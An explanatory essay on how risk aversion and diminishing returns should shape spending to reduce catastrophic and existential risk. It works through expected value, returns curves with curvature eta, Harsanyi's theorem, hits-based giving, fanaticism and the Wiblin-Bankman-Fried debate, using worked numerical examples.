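# Risk attitudes and diminishing returns in spending to reduce catastrophic risk

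## The decision and the concepts it needs

A catastrophic risk is the chance of an event that would kill a large share of humanity, such as a nuclear war or an engineered pandemic. If the event would end humanity or permanently ruin its prospects, philosophers call the risk existential. Governments, charitable foundations and private donors spend money to make such events less likely, but they disagree about how cautious to be with this money. One question is whether a funder should back the project with the best average result, even though it will probably achieve nothing. Another is whether the answer changes once a cause already has plenty of money.

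A choice between two options shows much of the disagreement. It comes from *How can risk aversion affect your cause prioritization?*, which Laura Duffy wrote in 2023 for Rethink Priorities, a research group that works with foundations and charities. Option A saves 10 people with 99% probability. Option B saves 1,200 people with 1% probability, and otherwise saves nobody.

The expected value of an option is the sum of each possible outcome's value multiplied by its probability. Counting each life saved as one unit:

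- Option A: 0.99 × 10 + 0.01 × 0 = 9.9 lives
- Option B: 0.01 × 1,200 + 0.99 × 0 = 12 lives

Risk neutrality means ranking options solely by the expected value of some particular thing, such as money or lives. Anyone who is risk neutral about lives saved takes B, but many people feel drawn to A. Duffy explains that whoever picks B will almost certainly save nobody, and will leave 10 people to die who could almost certainly have been saved. The discomfort grows as the payoff rises and the probability falls. A one in a hundred billion chance of saving 1.2 trillion lives still has an expected value of 12, so someone who is risk neutral about lives saved would rank it equal to B. Rethink Priorities' *Causes and uncertainty*, which introduces the series containing Duffy's report, explains that a proportional increase in the payoff can always make up for a fall in the probability, so the option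 with the highest expected value may be one that hardly ever succeeds.

### Why preventing a catastrophe is a long shot

Spending on prevention mostly looks like option B. In *How Should Risk and Ambiguity Affect Our Charitable Giving?* (2023), the philosopher Lara Buchak calls it "existential insurance" and describes it as spending a given sum to make a small existing chance of a massively bad event a little smaller. The expected benefit is the size of the loss multiplied by the change in its probability. For example, a hypothetical programme that lowers the chance of a catastrophe killing a billion people by one in a million saves 1,000 lives on average. That may be excellent value, but there is a 999,999 in a million chance that the money changes nothing.

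Buchak also describes a donor with $200 who lives in an area with a 30% chance of a major earthquake in the next 50 years. If the donor gives the money to the food bank, it will almost certainly mean that fewer people go hungry. Spending it on earthquake kits will do much more good than that if the earthquake comes and much less if it does not. In *On the desire to make a difference*, Greaves, MacAskill and colleagues (2022) imagine a more extreme case, in which a donor called Evie has $1,000 and thinks that preventing human extinction is extraordinarily valuable. The chance that her $1,000 decides whether humanity goes extinct is perhaps one in a trillion trillion. The earthquake donor's uncertainty is mainly about whether the disaster will happen, whereas Evie also faces the problem that, even if extinction threatens, her money is very unlikely to be what prevents it.

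Success in preventing a catastrophe is also harder to see than success in a rescue, where somebody can count the survivors. After a century without a nuclear war, a funder who spent money on preventing one cannot tell whether the spending worked or the war was never going to happen. Marginal Revolution's *The Prophet's Paradox* (2025) illustrates this with the captain of the Titanic, whom people blame for hitting the iceberg but would hardly have praised for missing it. The post also describes a critic who cited the 1980s warnings about ozone depletion as an exaggeration, although the harm was avoided partly because people acted on them.

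Voters behave in much the same way. *Myopic Voters and Natural Disaster Policy* (Healy and Malhotra, 2009) compares American election returns with government spending on natural disasters. It finds that voters reward the president's party for disaster relief but not for preparation, although it estimates that $1 of preparation prevents about $15 in future damage. That estimate was possible because natural disasters recur and leave a record. There is no such record for human extinction. Nuño Sempere's *Thresholds for funding existential risk interventions* reviews ways to judge the value of work to reduce existential risk. Its table lists randomised trials as impossible, natural experiments as unlikely, and direct estimates of the reduction in risk as feasible "with effort".

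### Two reasons for caution

People who turn down a long shot usually call themselves risk averse, and the phrase covers two different reasons.

The marginal return on spending toward a goal is the good that the next dollar does, and returns diminish when each further dollar does less good than the one before. In an essay on charitable giving, Tomasik (2013) explains that returns tend to diminish because a charity funds its most important projects and hires its best people first, so later dollars pay for weaker projects and less dedicated staff. A very rich donor also has limited attention, and finding hundreds of excellent small charities is much harder than finding two. Tomasik guesses that $1 billion in his own hands would do at most 300 to 500 times as much good as $1 million, though it is 1,000 times the money.

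The other reason is a dislike of uncertainty about the good itself. A person is risk averse about some quantity if she prefers a sure amount of it to a gamble with the same average. Greaves and colleagues give the textbook case of preferring $100 for certain to an even chance of $50 or $150. The preference needs a different defence when the quantity is lives, because most people can explain why their second $50 matters less to them than their first, but it is much harder to explain why the second fifty people would matter less.

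An invented example shows how different the two reasons are. Suppose the first million dollars a fund spends saves 100 lives, the second saves 60 and the third saves 40. The fund has $1 million and is offered a coin flip that would leave it with $2.1 million on heads and nothing on tails. The flip is worth $1.05 million on average, so a fund that was risk neutral about money would accept. But heads would save 164 lives and tails none, an average of 82, while keeping the million would save 100. A fund that is risk neutral about lives saved would therefore decline the flip, and its caution about money would come entirely from diminishing returns.

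If the offer is instead stated in lives, as 80 saved for certain or an even chance of saving 164 or none, the same fund takes the gamble, because it saves 82 lives on average. A fund that prefers the certain 80 is averse to uncertainty about the good itself, and facts about staffing or the supply of projects cannot explain its choice. Duffy's original choice is also between options stated in lives, so diminishing returns to money cannot justify picking A.

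Writers often isolate one reason by assuming the other away. In *Against much financial risk tolerance* (2023), Trammell argues that philanthropists should invest about as cautiously as other people do, while assuming that they are risk neutral about the good they achieve. He notes that his argument is compatible even with the view that one should accept a 51% chance of doubling the world against a 49% chance of destroying it. Duffy instead models several kinds of aversion to uncertainty about the good and leaves out diminishing returns. Rethink Priorities lists this omission among her report's limitations, noting that the results therefore apply only to small sums spent at one time.

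### The returns curve

How much caution diminishing returns justify depends on how fast they diminish. The returns curve is the function from total spending on a goal, by all funders, to the good achieved. Economists usually give it a standard form, which they borrowed from the study of how people value their own consumption:

u(x) = x^(1−η) / (1−η) if η is not 1, and u(x) = ln x if η = 1

Here x is total spending, u is the good achieved, and η (the Greek letter eta) is the curvature, which economists call the coefficient of relative risk aversion. The next dollar is worth 1/x^η, so when total spending rises by 1%, the value of the next dollar falls by roughly η%. For η above 1 the formula gives negative values of u, but this isn't a problem because only the differences between them matter.

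| η | What doubling the total budget does | Value of the next dollar after the doubling | An even chance of doubling or halving the total budget |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | Doubles the good achieved | Unchanged | Worth taking |
| 1 | Adds a fixed amount of good, the same at every doubling | Half what it was | Exactly neutral |
| 2 | Adds half as much good as the previous doubling did | A quarter of what it was | Worth refusing |

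At η = 0 the curve is a straight line, so there is no reason for caution about money. At η = 1, going from $10 million to $20 million does as much good as going from $100 million to $200 million. At η = 2 the good achieved approaches a ceiling, and each doubling of the budget closes half of the remaining gap. The last column shows the attitude to risk that each curve implies. The bet raises the budget by 25% on average, but a funder who cares only about expected good should be indifferent to it at η = 1 and refuse it at η = 2.

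Putting Tomasik's guess about the billion dollars into the formula gives an η of about 0.10 if the ratio is 500 and about 0.17 if it is 300. At these values the curve bends only slightly, and other estimates of η are far higher. His guess also concerns one donor's money, while the x in the formula is everyone's. Trammell stresses this point and includes government spending, and even what poor people spend on their own needs, in the total. Someone who adds $1,000 to a cause with $100 million moves along such a short stretch of the curve that it is practically straight. If her gains and losses are unrelated to those of the other funders, she has little reason to avoid risk, however sharply the whole curve bends.

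The formula assumes that curvature is the same at every level of spending, which it may not be. With η at zero or above, the formula also can't describe a project whose marginal returns rise at first. For example, half a vaccine factory is worth almost nothing until somebody pays for the other half.

### Three things a funder may be averse to

Dislike of uncertainty about the good comes in more than one form. Rethink Priorities distinguishes three, according to what the person wants to avoid.

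*Bad outcomes for the world.* A funder pays for pandemic preparedness, even at a somewhat lower expected value, because she gives the collapse of civilisation more weight than its probability alone warrants.

Evie wants to avoid having made no difference, so she gives her $1,000 to a malaria charity, because money spent on preventing extinction would almost certainly change nothing.

*Unknown probabilities.* A foundation prefers a vaccination campaign with a measured success rate over a research project whose chance of success its advisers estimate at anywhere from 0.1% to 10%.

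Aversion to bad outcomes is easy to confuse with aversion to making no difference, but the two can favor opposite choices. Whether they do depends on what the 1% is a probability of, which the description of A and B doesn't specify. Suppose that 1,210 people are already in danger, 10 in one place and 1,200 in another, and that 1% is the chance that the larger rescue works. Under B, all 1,210 will almost certainly die, so a funder who above all wants to avoid the worst outcome picks A.

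Suppose instead that the 1,200 people are safe unless a disaster strikes, that the disaster has a 1% chance of striking, and that B would prevent it. A now leaves a 1% chance of 1,200 deaths, so the same funder has reason to prefer B. A funder who strongly dislikes making no difference picks A in both situations, since B achieves nothing in 99 cases out of 100. Spending to prevent catastrophe usually resembles the second situation, as does a variation of Duffy's in which B would save only 900 people. B's expected value then drops to 9, below A's 9.9, but she observes that someone especially concerned to avoid the worst might still choose B.

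Another of her variations involves unknown probabilities. Option C has an estimated 3% chance of saving 1,200 people and an estimated 1% chance of causing 1,800 deaths, but the chooser is unsure of both estimates. At face value, C is worth 36 − 18 = 18 lives, more than A or B. Someone averse to ambiguity hesitates to choose C because the estimates are uncertain. Buchak points out that this attitude is independent of the others. How much weight someone gives to outcomes with known probabilities doesn't determine what they do when the probabilities are unknown.

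### Five views

Five views of how to spend against catastrophe follow from these distinctions.

*Risk neutrality about the good done* means maximising expected good and accepting that most of the money may achieve nothing. *Caution grounded in diminishing returns* keeps that aim, but means being more careful with money the more sharply returns diminish. *Risk aversion about outcomes* means giving extra weight to the worse ways the whole world might turn out; its best-known formal version is Buchak's risk-weighted expected utility. *Difference-making risk aversion* means giving extra weight to the chance that one's own action does no good or does harm, and people who hold this view are often wary of unknown probabilities too. *Public cost-benefit analysis* is done from a government's position, and compares the cost of a safety measure with what the people protected would give up for the reduction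 in risk.

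## The case for risk neutrality about the good done

Several arguments support a risk-neutral funder's preference for a 1% chance of saving 1,200 people over a near-certainty of saving 10. They start from different premises, so someone who rejects one argument can still accept another. Some apply to human extinction much better than others.

### Equal lives

The simplest argument is that the thousandth life saved matters as much as the first, even if the thousandth dollar matters less. Wilkinson's *In defence of fanaticism* holds that an additional human life is worth the same however many lives there already are, so saving 1,200 people is 120 times as good as saving 10. Barrett's *In Defence of Moderation* (2024) disagrees with Wilkinson about what follows, but agrees that valuing each additional life less would be morally arbitrary. Barrett thinks this is even harder to deny about suffering,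 since one more life of misery is just as bad as the one before it.

This removes the explanation that makes caution about money reasonable, but it isn't enough to establish risk neutrality. In *A paradox for tiny probabilities and enormous values*, Beckstead and Thomas (2023) separate the value of an outcome from its utility, the number a decision-maker multiplies by the probability. Someone can agree that 1,200 lives are worth 120 times as much as 10 and still give them less than 120 times the weight when choosing between gambles. Beckstead and Thomas call this "pure" risk aversion, and ruling it out takes a further argument.

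### The axioms of expected utility

The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Moral Decision-Making Under Uncertainty* gives maximising expected utility as the advice of orthodox decision theory. In the 1940s John von Neumann and Oskar Morgenstern proved that anyone whose preferences satisfy four axioms chooses as if she were following this advice. She must be able to compare any two options. Her preferences must be transitive, so that if she prefers A to B and B to C, she prefers A to C. They must be continuous, meaning that if B lies between A and C, some gamble between A and C is exactly as good as B. The fourth axiom, independence, provides most of the argument against risk aversion.

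Independence requires a decision-maker to ignore any circumstances in which her options have the same result. Suppose a fund must choose between two vaccine projects before an election. If the opposition wins, the new government will take over whichever project the fund chose and use it to save 500 people. If the opposition loses, the first project will save 10 people for certain, and the second will have an even chance of saving 25. The fund should therefore consider only which project is better if the opposition loses. It doesn't matter whether the new government would save 500 people or 5,000, because the fund's choice doesn't affect that number.

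Defenders of the axioms argue that breaking them has bad consequences. Barrett notes that people who follow rival theories can fall victim to a "money pump", a series of trades that each look worthwhile but together guarantee a loss. Buchak still rejects the independence axiom, for reasons that concern risk aversion about outcomes.

Even someone who accepts every axiom can be risk-averse about the number of lives saved, because the theorem implies only that she maximises the expectation of *some* utility function. If her utility is the square root of the number of people saved, for example, she satisfies all the axioms but prefers the near-certainty of saving 10 people (expected utility 3.1) to the long shot (0.35).

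To rule out the square-root funder, defenders of risk neutrality need a claim about how to measure value. Beckstead and Thomas report that some philosophers, including John Broome, find the question "how much better?" ambiguous until expected value theory gives it a meaning. On this view, calling one benefit 120 times as good as another means that a 1 in 120 chance of the first is as good as the second for certain. This funder weighs 1,200 lives only about 11 times as heavily as 10, so she can't also say that they are 120 times as good. Her measure of value already accounts for all her caution, so she has no further aversion to risk. But she could accept this definition and conclude that each additional life saved really is worth less, and the axioms alone can't show that she is wrong.

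### Harsanyi's theorem

In 1955 the economist John Harsanyi connected the axioms to the number of people who benefit. He assumed that each person's preferences satisfy the axioms of expected utility, that society's ranking of options satisfies them too, and that society is indifferent between two options whenever every individual is. It follows that society's utility is a weighted sum of the individuals' utilities:

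W = a₁u₁ + a₂u₂ + … + aₙuₙ

An impartial society gives everyone the same weight. If survival is also worth the same to each person, every additional survivor raises W by the same amount, and society should maximise the expected number of survivors.

Duffy's two options illustrate the appeal of risk neutrality. Suppose the same 1,200 people are in danger under both, and the 10 saved under Option A are chosen at random from among them. Each person's chance of rescue is then 0.99 × 10/1,200, or 0.825%, under A and 1% under B. All 1,200 would prefer B, so a funder who chooses A because she dislikes risk gives each of them a worse chance of survival.

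The agreement disappears if A's 10 beneficiaries are different people, since they would prefer A. Equal weights still favour B, but the funder can no longer say she is doing what everyone wants. A funder may also value a community's survival beyond what it is worth to its members, and Harsanyi's sum leaves that out. His original theorem also concerns a fixed group of people, so it does not cover future generations whose existence depends on avoiding extinction. Beckstead and Thomas cite later work that extends this kind of reasoning and argues for a utility function with no upper limit.

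### Hits-based giving

Another argument is that if a funder makes many independent choices of the same kind, her average result will almost certainly be close to the expected value. Zhao, in *Ignore Risk; Maximize Expected Moral Value*, thinks the usual arguments for maximising expected moral value fail to support it over risk-averse alternatives. He argues instead that all but the most risk-averse people, when considering a long series of decisions as a whole, would want to choose the option with the highest expected value every time.

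Hits-based giving is a practical version of risk neutrality about the good done. Karnofsky (2016), in *Hits-based giving*, set it out for Open Philanthropy, a large American funder that has since become Coefficient Giving. He wrote that the funder was open to supporting work with a more than 90% chance of failure if the expected value was high enough. He suspected that much of the best philanthropy fails, and that a few enormous successes account for a large share of the good it does. Coefficient Giving's current statement, *Hits-Based Giving*, rates two $1 million grants as equally promising when one would certainly prevent 500 premature deaths and the other has a 10% chance of preventing 5,000 and otherwise achieves nothing.

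The best remaining opportunities may well be long shots, because ideas with strong evidence and wide appeal have probably found funding already. Coefficient Giving adds that philanthropists, unlike governments and companies, don't have to justify each project to voters or shareholders. Its main historical example is the Rockefeller Foundation's support for agricultural research, which led to the Green Revolution and is widely credited with saving about a billion people from starvation. Venture capital has a similar pattern. According to *High risk high reward philanthropy*, 40% of venture deals return less than the original investment, while in the most successful funds about 20% of deals produce 90% of the returns.

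A list of famous successes can't show how often such bets succeed, because people record the failures less carefully. *How many hits does hits-based giving get?* (Wildeford 2016) proposed a study to estimate the success rate. Coefficient Giving reports some disappointments, including research on gene drives against malaria that has advanced the science but not yet saved lives. It also suspects that its estimates are more often too optimistic than too pessimistic, and treats this as a practical reason to favour safer grants. A risk-neutral funder can agree, because lowering an inflated estimate corrects the expected value and doesn't require any aversion to risk.

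Suppose a fund makes 20 independent grants of $1 million, each with a 5% chance of saving 2,000 people and otherwise no effect. The chance that at least one succeeds is 1 − 0.95²⁰, or about 64%, and the fund saves 2,000 people on average. A more cautious fund that saves exactly 80 people with each $1 million would save 1,600 with the same $20 million.

| Number of grants | Chance that every risky grant fails | Chance that the risky fund saves fewer people than the cautious one |
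|---|---|---|
| 1 | 95% | 95% |
| 20 | 36% | 36% |
| 100 | 0.6% | 26% |
| 1,000 | Practically zero | 6% |

The improvement is real but slow. Even with 100 grants, the risky fund has about a one in four chance of doing worse.

The figures are the same if 20 donors make one grant each. Each donor will probably achieve nothing, but together they have a 64% chance of at least one success. Wilkinson uses this idea to answer the philosopher Bradley Monton, who objects that people live only once, and too briefly for their long shots to average out. Wilkinson argues that how well the world goes depends on countless people's decisions, so it is a good policy for all of them to maximise expected value. He concedes that a person might still care about how much good she does herself.

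This depends on the grants being independent. If the 20 projects rely on one scientific theory that has a 5% chance of being true, they succeed or fail together. The average is still 2,000 lives, but the chance of any success falls from 64% to 5%.

### Averaging and extinction

Work to prevent extinction looks much more like the 20 projects that share a theory. Venture investors who lose their money on one company can try again with the next, but nobody gets a second try after an extinction. The grants also all concern the same event. Suppose 20 programmes each lower the chance of extinction this century by 1 in 100,000. If their effects add up, together they lower it by 1 in 5,000, which leaves a 99.98% chance that the whole portfolio doesn't change whether humanity survives. A portfolio 250 times as large would still have a 95% chance of making no difference. More programmes make a success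 more likely, but they can't produce many separate successes to average over, because once one programme has prevented an extinction, another that would have prevented the same one adds nothing.

A funder could try to average out the risk across all her giving, including malaria nets and schools. That also fails if extinction is far worse than anything else she deals with. The law of large numbers has little bearing on a total that depends mostly on one bet, however many small bets she also makes.

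The argument still holds for disasters short of extinction, such as regional epidemics, because they recur in different places and decades, so bets against them average out. Many of the steps toward preventing extinction also resemble ordinary grants. Some vaccine projects will work and some campaigns will change a law, so a funder who supports many of them can expect a few to succeed. Coefficient Giving supported advocacy for pandemic preparedness after COVID-19, for example, but most of the proposed government funding was never authorised. A funder can learn from a failure like that, even though she'll never observe whether the work would have prevented an extinction.

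To justify risk neutrality about extinction itself, a funder has to rely mainly on the equal value of lives, the axioms of expected utility theory and Harsanyi's theorem. None of these arguments requires the choice to be repeated. For example, the 1,200 people in danger prefer a 1% chance of rescue to a 0.825% chance even if the choice arises only once.

### Fanaticism

Many people find it absurd that risk neutrality about lives can favor a tiny chance of an enormous benefit over saving people for certain. Barrett imagines a doner who can either save 1,000 people for certain through a malaria charity or fund research on a mythical substance, which has a one in a billion billion chance of producing a billion billion billion happy lives. The research has an expected value of a billion lives, so a risk-neutral donor would fund it and let the 1,000 people die. In general, a probability p of producing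 more than n/p lives has a higher expected value than saving n people for certain, however small p is.

Wilkinson uses "fanaticism" for the view that, for any sure good and any probability above zero, a gamble with that probability of a large enough finite prize is better. *On Two Arguments for Fanaticism* (Russell 2021) also states the view for harms, which is closer to the prevention of catastrophe. In that version, for every bad outcome, some tiny chance of an extreme disaster is even worse.

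Wilkinson accepts fanaticism and distrusts the intuition against it because people handle small probabilities badly. In one study he cites, many respondents considered an operation with a 1% chance of permanent harm no worse than one with no risk. Barrett replies that his own conviction that fanaticism is wrong has grown stronger with reflection.

The continuum argument is meant to derive fanaticism from steps that nearly everyone would accept. In the version by Beckstead and Thomas, a dying man holds a ticket for one more year of happy life. The devil offers to exchange it for one that gives 10 years with probability 0.999. He accepts, and the devil offers 100 years with probability 0.999². Each trade multiplies the years by 10 and lowers the probability by only 0.1%, so each looks like an excellent deal. After 50,000 trades, his ticket offers 10⁵⁰⁰⁰⁰ years but has less than one chance in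 10²¹ of working, and he dies that night.

There are only three possible responses. One can be "reckless" and accept that the last ticket is better than the first. One can be "timid" and say that at some point no prize, however large, makes up for a slightly lower probability. Or one can give up transitivity and say that each ticket is better than the one before it but the last is not better than the first.

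Beckstead and Thomas argue that both recklessness and timidity have serious drawbacks. The usual way to be timid is to put a ceiling on utility. How much a good deed matters then depends on how close the world already is to the ceiling, which depends in turn on how well people lived in ancient Egypt or in distant galaxies. Barrett rejects fanaticism but also objects to such a ceiling. He describes a donor who is almost certain that the world already contains enough happy people to be near the ceiling. If utility is capped in this way, she should prefer a one in a billion billion chance of adding one person to a nearly empty world over a near-certainty of adding 10⁶⁰ people to a world near the ceiling.

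The St Petersburg gamble is a problem for recklessness. In this gamble, someone flips a coin until it lands heads. Heads on the first flip saves 2 people, on the second 4, on the third 8, and so on. Each possible result adds one life to the expected value (½ × 2, ¼ × 4, …), so the total is infinite. A reckless person must therefore rank the gamble above every result it could have. With weak additional assumptions, recklessness also implies that any chance of an infinite good outranks any finite good.

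### The defence of moderation

Barrett thinks it is reasonable to ignore sufficiently small probabilities. He responds to the devil example by arguing that the boundary between probabilities that matter and those that don't is vague. Losing one hair never seems to make a man bald, but it doesn't follow that nobody is bald. Similarly, no single trade seems to take the ticket across the boundary, although the last ticket is clearly past it.

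Defenders of fanaticism also argue from consistency, and Barrett replies that fanatics face the same difficulties. Wilkinson objects that people who reject fanaticism must let remote events they can't affect influence their choices. Barrett cites Russell's result that, if value has no upper limit, nobody can consistently accept both stochastic dominance and the full principle that such events are irrelevant. Stochastic dominance is the rule that improving some of a gamble's possible results, without changing their probabilities, makes the gamble better.

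Both sides are also vulnerable to money pumps. Someone who ignores small probabilities can pay for a safe option and then, whatever she learns next, pay again to exchange it for the risky option she could have had for free. A fanatic who holds a St Petersburg gamble will pay a little to swap it for a slightly better one. The new gamble always pays out a finite amount, and once she sees that amount, she will pay any sum to swap back to the original gamble.

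Barrett makes a good case that consistency gives no decisive reason to be a fanatic. His vague boundary is less convincing as a guide to action, because someone who faces the trades one at a time still has to refuse one of them. He admits that on his preferred version, which ignores tiny chances of making an enormous difference, she may trade all the way down and then pay to get her first ticket back. Vagueness doesn't prevent this. Tarsney (2023) goes further in *Against Anti-Fanaticism*, arguing that no one can satisfy the intuitions against fanaticism in full generality.

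### Does preventing catastrophe require fanaticism?

A funder needs to settle this dispute only if the probabilities she deals with are small enough for a moderate to ignore. As with Evie, the chance that one donor averts a catastrophe can be far smaller than the chance of the catastrophe itself. If a society faces a 1% chance of catastrophe this century, hardly anyone would call it fanatical to take precautions, but one citizen's $1,000 might have only a one in 100 billion chance of averting the catastrophe.

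*Some thoughts on fanaticism*, an essay on the ethics of the long-term future, compares this with wearing a seatbelt. Driving 500 miles carries about a one in a million chance of death, or about one in 500 million per mile. A driver who ignored probabilities that small would never wear a seatbelt on a short trip, although the lifetime chance of dying in a car crash is about 1 in 100. The essay proposes judging repeated or collective actions together, so that a small donation counts as part of humanity's whole effort. A reader objects in a comment that a driver's decision today influences her decisions on later trips, but a donor has far less influence over what the rest of humanity does.

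The objection has force for a moderate donor acting alone, but moderates have a problem as a group. If a million donors each ignore a one in 100 billion chance, a worthwhile $1 billion programme goes unfunded. Risk-neutral donors avoid this problem because their small expected contributions add up to the programme's full value.

The amount of money needed to avoid the problem depends on the threshold. The essay cites an estimate by Hilary Greaves and William MacAskill, which it calls conservative, that spending $1 billion on AI safety would lower the risk by about 1 in 100,000. The table compares this estimate with three thresholds that Barrett reports, on the rough assumption that risk falls in proportion to spending.

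| Probabilities to ignore | Smallest spending that would count |
|---|---|
| Below 1 in 10,000 (Buffon, 1777) | $10 billion |
| Below 1 in 144,768 (Condorcet, 1785) | About $690 million |
| Below 1 in 2 quadrillion (Monton, 2019) | 5 cents |

Under Monton's threshold, even the smallest donor can support this work without being a fanatic, but under the two older thresholds only a government or a very large group of funders can. The estimate of the donor's influence matters as much as the choice of threshold. At the rate in the table, $1,000 has a one in 100 billion chance of making the difference, which is ten trillion times the chance that Greaves and colleagues gave Evie's $1,000 in their example.

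The case for the $1 billion programme also does not depend on an astronomically large benefit. If the programme has a 1 in 100,000 chance of preventing the deaths of 8 billion people, it saves 80,000 lives on average, at $12,500 each. The essay estimates that malaria nets save a life for about $4,000, so the nets do roughly three times as much good per dollar for people alive today. Also counting two future generations of the same size would almost close the gap.

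Fanaticism becomes unavoidable much later, when a funder has paid for the good projects and is considering very poor ones. If the future could hold 10²⁴ people, spending $4,000 on anything that lowers the risk of extinction by more than 1 in 10²⁴ has a higher expected value than spending it on nets. The essay supports much more spending on existential risk, but it opposes funding a researcher whose work lowers the risk by 1 in 10²⁰ and favours giving the money to a charity that helps people now. A risk-neutral funder would value that researcher's work at 10,000 lives and would fund it if it cost $4,000.

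## Caution that follows from diminishing returns

A funder who is risk-neutral about lives can still turn down a bet that would increase her money on average. The fund in the opening section refused a coin flip for $2.1 million because its second million would save fewer lives than its first. People who hold this view are cautious about money only to the extent that returns diminish, so their disagreements with each other are mostly about facts.

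Even a very bold donor can accept that returns diminish. In an April 2022 interview with 80,000 Hours, which advises people on doing good with their careers, Sam Bankman-Fried, the founder of the cryptocurrency exchange FTX, held that the value of doing good never diminishes. He treated whether a donor can run out of useful things to fund as a separate question. Fighting a single tropical disease can take a billion dollars a year, so he guessed that the world could use at least $100 billion before good opportunities ran short. He concluded that donors should be "pretty aggressive".

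### A billion for certain, or a chance of fifteen

Robert Wiblin, who conducted the interview, called this approach "totally rational" in the episode's description and illustrated it with two choices. Someone offered either $1 million to keep or a 10% chance of $15 million should take the million, because losing would be devastating and winning would add little to her happiness. But someone offered either $1 billion to donate or a 10% chance of $15 billion should take the gamble, because it is worth $1.5 billion on average.

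FTX collapsed that November, and the columnist Matt Yglesias criticised the passage in Slow Boring's *Some thoughts on the FTX collapse*. He accepts the reasoning for millions of dollars given to global health. If 100 donors each take a 10% chance of $15 million, they give $150 million on average, compared with $100 million if they all play it safe. But he rejects it for billions given to grant-making and political advocacy, where he thinks returns clearly diminish. Instability is also a drawback in itself, since few people want to join a project that may vanish without warning.

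Wiblin (2022), in *Clarifications on diminishing returns and risk aversion in giving*, largely agreed, and described his original wording as somewhere between an oversimplification and an error. A foundation with $15 billion would provide most of the money in the niche causes Bankman-Fried cared about. It would more than double their resources, and perhaps increase them as much as fivefold, and its last grant would probably do less than half as much good per dollar as its first. Wiblin leaned towards the certain billion, though he thought either choice was defensible. He would still prefer a 10% chance of $15 million to a certain $1 million, because $15 million spread over several years would increase his preferred causes' funding by less than 1%. He also favoured caution for two practical reasons. A foundation that gambles away its endowment leaves other people's work half finished, and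 donors tend to lose money at the same time.

Misha Yagudin objected in a comment that the post never looked at an actual returns curve. He argued that the claim that diminishing returns justify *some* caution is trivial and tells a donor little about what to do. He estimated that the certain billion would be the better choice only if another $15 billion made the marginal dollar at least three times less effective. He doubted that it would, because he thought donors could find ways to spend such sums about as well as they were already spending their marginal dollars.

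His threefold figure is easy to reconstruct. The gamble provides 1.5 times as much money on average, so it is the worse choice only if the $15 billion does less than about two thirds as much good per dollar as the certain billion. If the value of each additional dollar falls in a straight line, the average good per dollar drops that far when the last dollar is worth a little under a third of the first. If the value falls fastest at the start, as it does on the standard curves, a smaller drop from first dollar to last is enough to make the gamble worse.

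### Working the example

Suppose other funders have committed $10 billion to the cause and will spend it whatever happens. The certain billion raises the total from $10 billion to $11 billion. The gamble has a 10% chance of raising it to $25 billion, two and a half times the original sum, which is within the range Wiblin had in mind. With u as the returns curve and money in billions, the expected gains are:

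- Certain billion: u(11) − u(10)
- Gamble: 0.1 × [u(25) − u(10)]

At η = 1, for example, the certain billion is worth ln(11/10) = 0.0953 and the gamble is worth 0.1 × ln(25/10) = 0.0916. The units differ between values of η, so figures are comparable only within a row. The last column repeats the choice with $1 million and $15 million, still alongside $10 billion from others.

| η | Certain $1 billion | 10% chance of $15 billion | Gamble's gain ÷ certain gain | The same ratio in millions |
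|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1.000 | 1.500 | 1.50 | 1.50 |
| 0.375 | 0.414 | 0.522 | 1.26 | 1.50 |
| 1 | 0.0953 | 0.0916 | 0.96 | 1.50 |
| 2 | 0.0091 | 0.0060 | 0.66 | 1.50 |

The gamble is better when returns are linear and at η = 0.375, a value Open Philanthropy has used for global health. It is slightly worse at η = 1 and clearly worse at η = 2. The two options are equally good at an η of about 0.9, where the extra $15 billion would reduce the marginal dollar's effectiveness by a factor of only about 2.3.

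When the stakes are in the millions, curvature hardly matters, because a gift of $15 million raises the total by only 0.15%. The certain $1 million would be the better choice only if η were above 600. Two donors with different amounts at stake can therefore agree completely about the returns curve, yet one can be right to gamble and the other to play safe.

The answer also depends on how much others are spending. At η = 1, the gamble is the better choice if others spend more than about $11.5 billion, and at η = 2, if they spend more than $27 billion. Wiblin's estimate that resources would grow by a factor of two to five implies that others would spend between $15 billion (for a factor of two) and $3.75 billion (for a factor of five). At η = 1, his estimate doesn't settle the choice, because the gamble is better at $15 billion but worse at $3.75 billion.

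Yagudin had a larger pool in mind. He estimated that effective altruism, the movement to which most of these donors belonged, had about $60 billion available in April 2022 and $20 billion by November. At η = 1, the gamble is better than the certain billion with either sum. Wiblin replied that buying control of the chipmaker TSMC, one of Yagudin's ideas for large-scale spending, would tie up more than $200 billion. He recalled that this was roughly 100 times all spending on targeted AI alignment work up to then, which implies a total of about $2 billion. If that is the relevant pool, the certain billion is slightly better even at η = 0.375. Much of the disagreement is therefore about which funders and projects belong to the same cause.

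Double-or-nothing bets are much easier to judge. According to Slow Boring, Bankman-Fried thought that someone as rich as he was should be indifferent to such a bet at even odds. If returns diminish at all, the bet is a bad one, and for a billionaire the expected loss can be large. If a donor has $10 billion, others have another $10 billion and η is 1, accepting the bet is as bad in expectation as throwing away $2.7 billion.

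### Why returns might be logarithmic

Many people who write about philanthropy assume η = 1 by default. A popular method of comparing problems multiplies a problem's importance, its tractability and its neglectedness, meaning how little money it receives. *Beware point estimates of problem difficulty* explains that if importance and tractability stay constant as spending grows, total impact is proportional to the logarithm of spending, which corresponds to η = 1. But this result depends on the simplifying assumption that importance and tractability stay constant, and the method gives no reason to believe that assumption.

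Owen Cotton-Barratt, then a researcher at Oxford University's Future of Humanity Institute, offered a reason. He considers problems that somebody needs to solve only once, such as building an economical fusion reactor. Each has a difficulty D: spending solves the problem completely once it reaches D, and achieves nothing before then. Nobody knows D in advance, even to within a factor of ten. He suggests treating every factor of ten as equally likely, between a lowest plausible difficulty x and a highest plausible difficulty y. Statisticians call this a log-uniform prior, a prior being the probabilities someone assigns before the work begins. The chance of success by the time spending reaches z is then the share of the range that z has covered:

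Chance of success = ln(z/x) / ln(y/x)

The next dollar adds 1 / (z × ln(y/x)) to this chance. Its value is therefore proportional to 1/z, which is the standard curve with η = 1.

For example, if a vaccine might cost anything from $1 million to $1 billion to develop, and each doubling of spending adds 10 percentage points to the chance of success, then the first doubling costs $1 million and the last costs $500 million. A funder who has spent $100 million without success can rule out the lower costs, which initially had two thirds of the probability. This raises the chance that the vaccine will cost between $100 million and $200 million from 10% to 30%.

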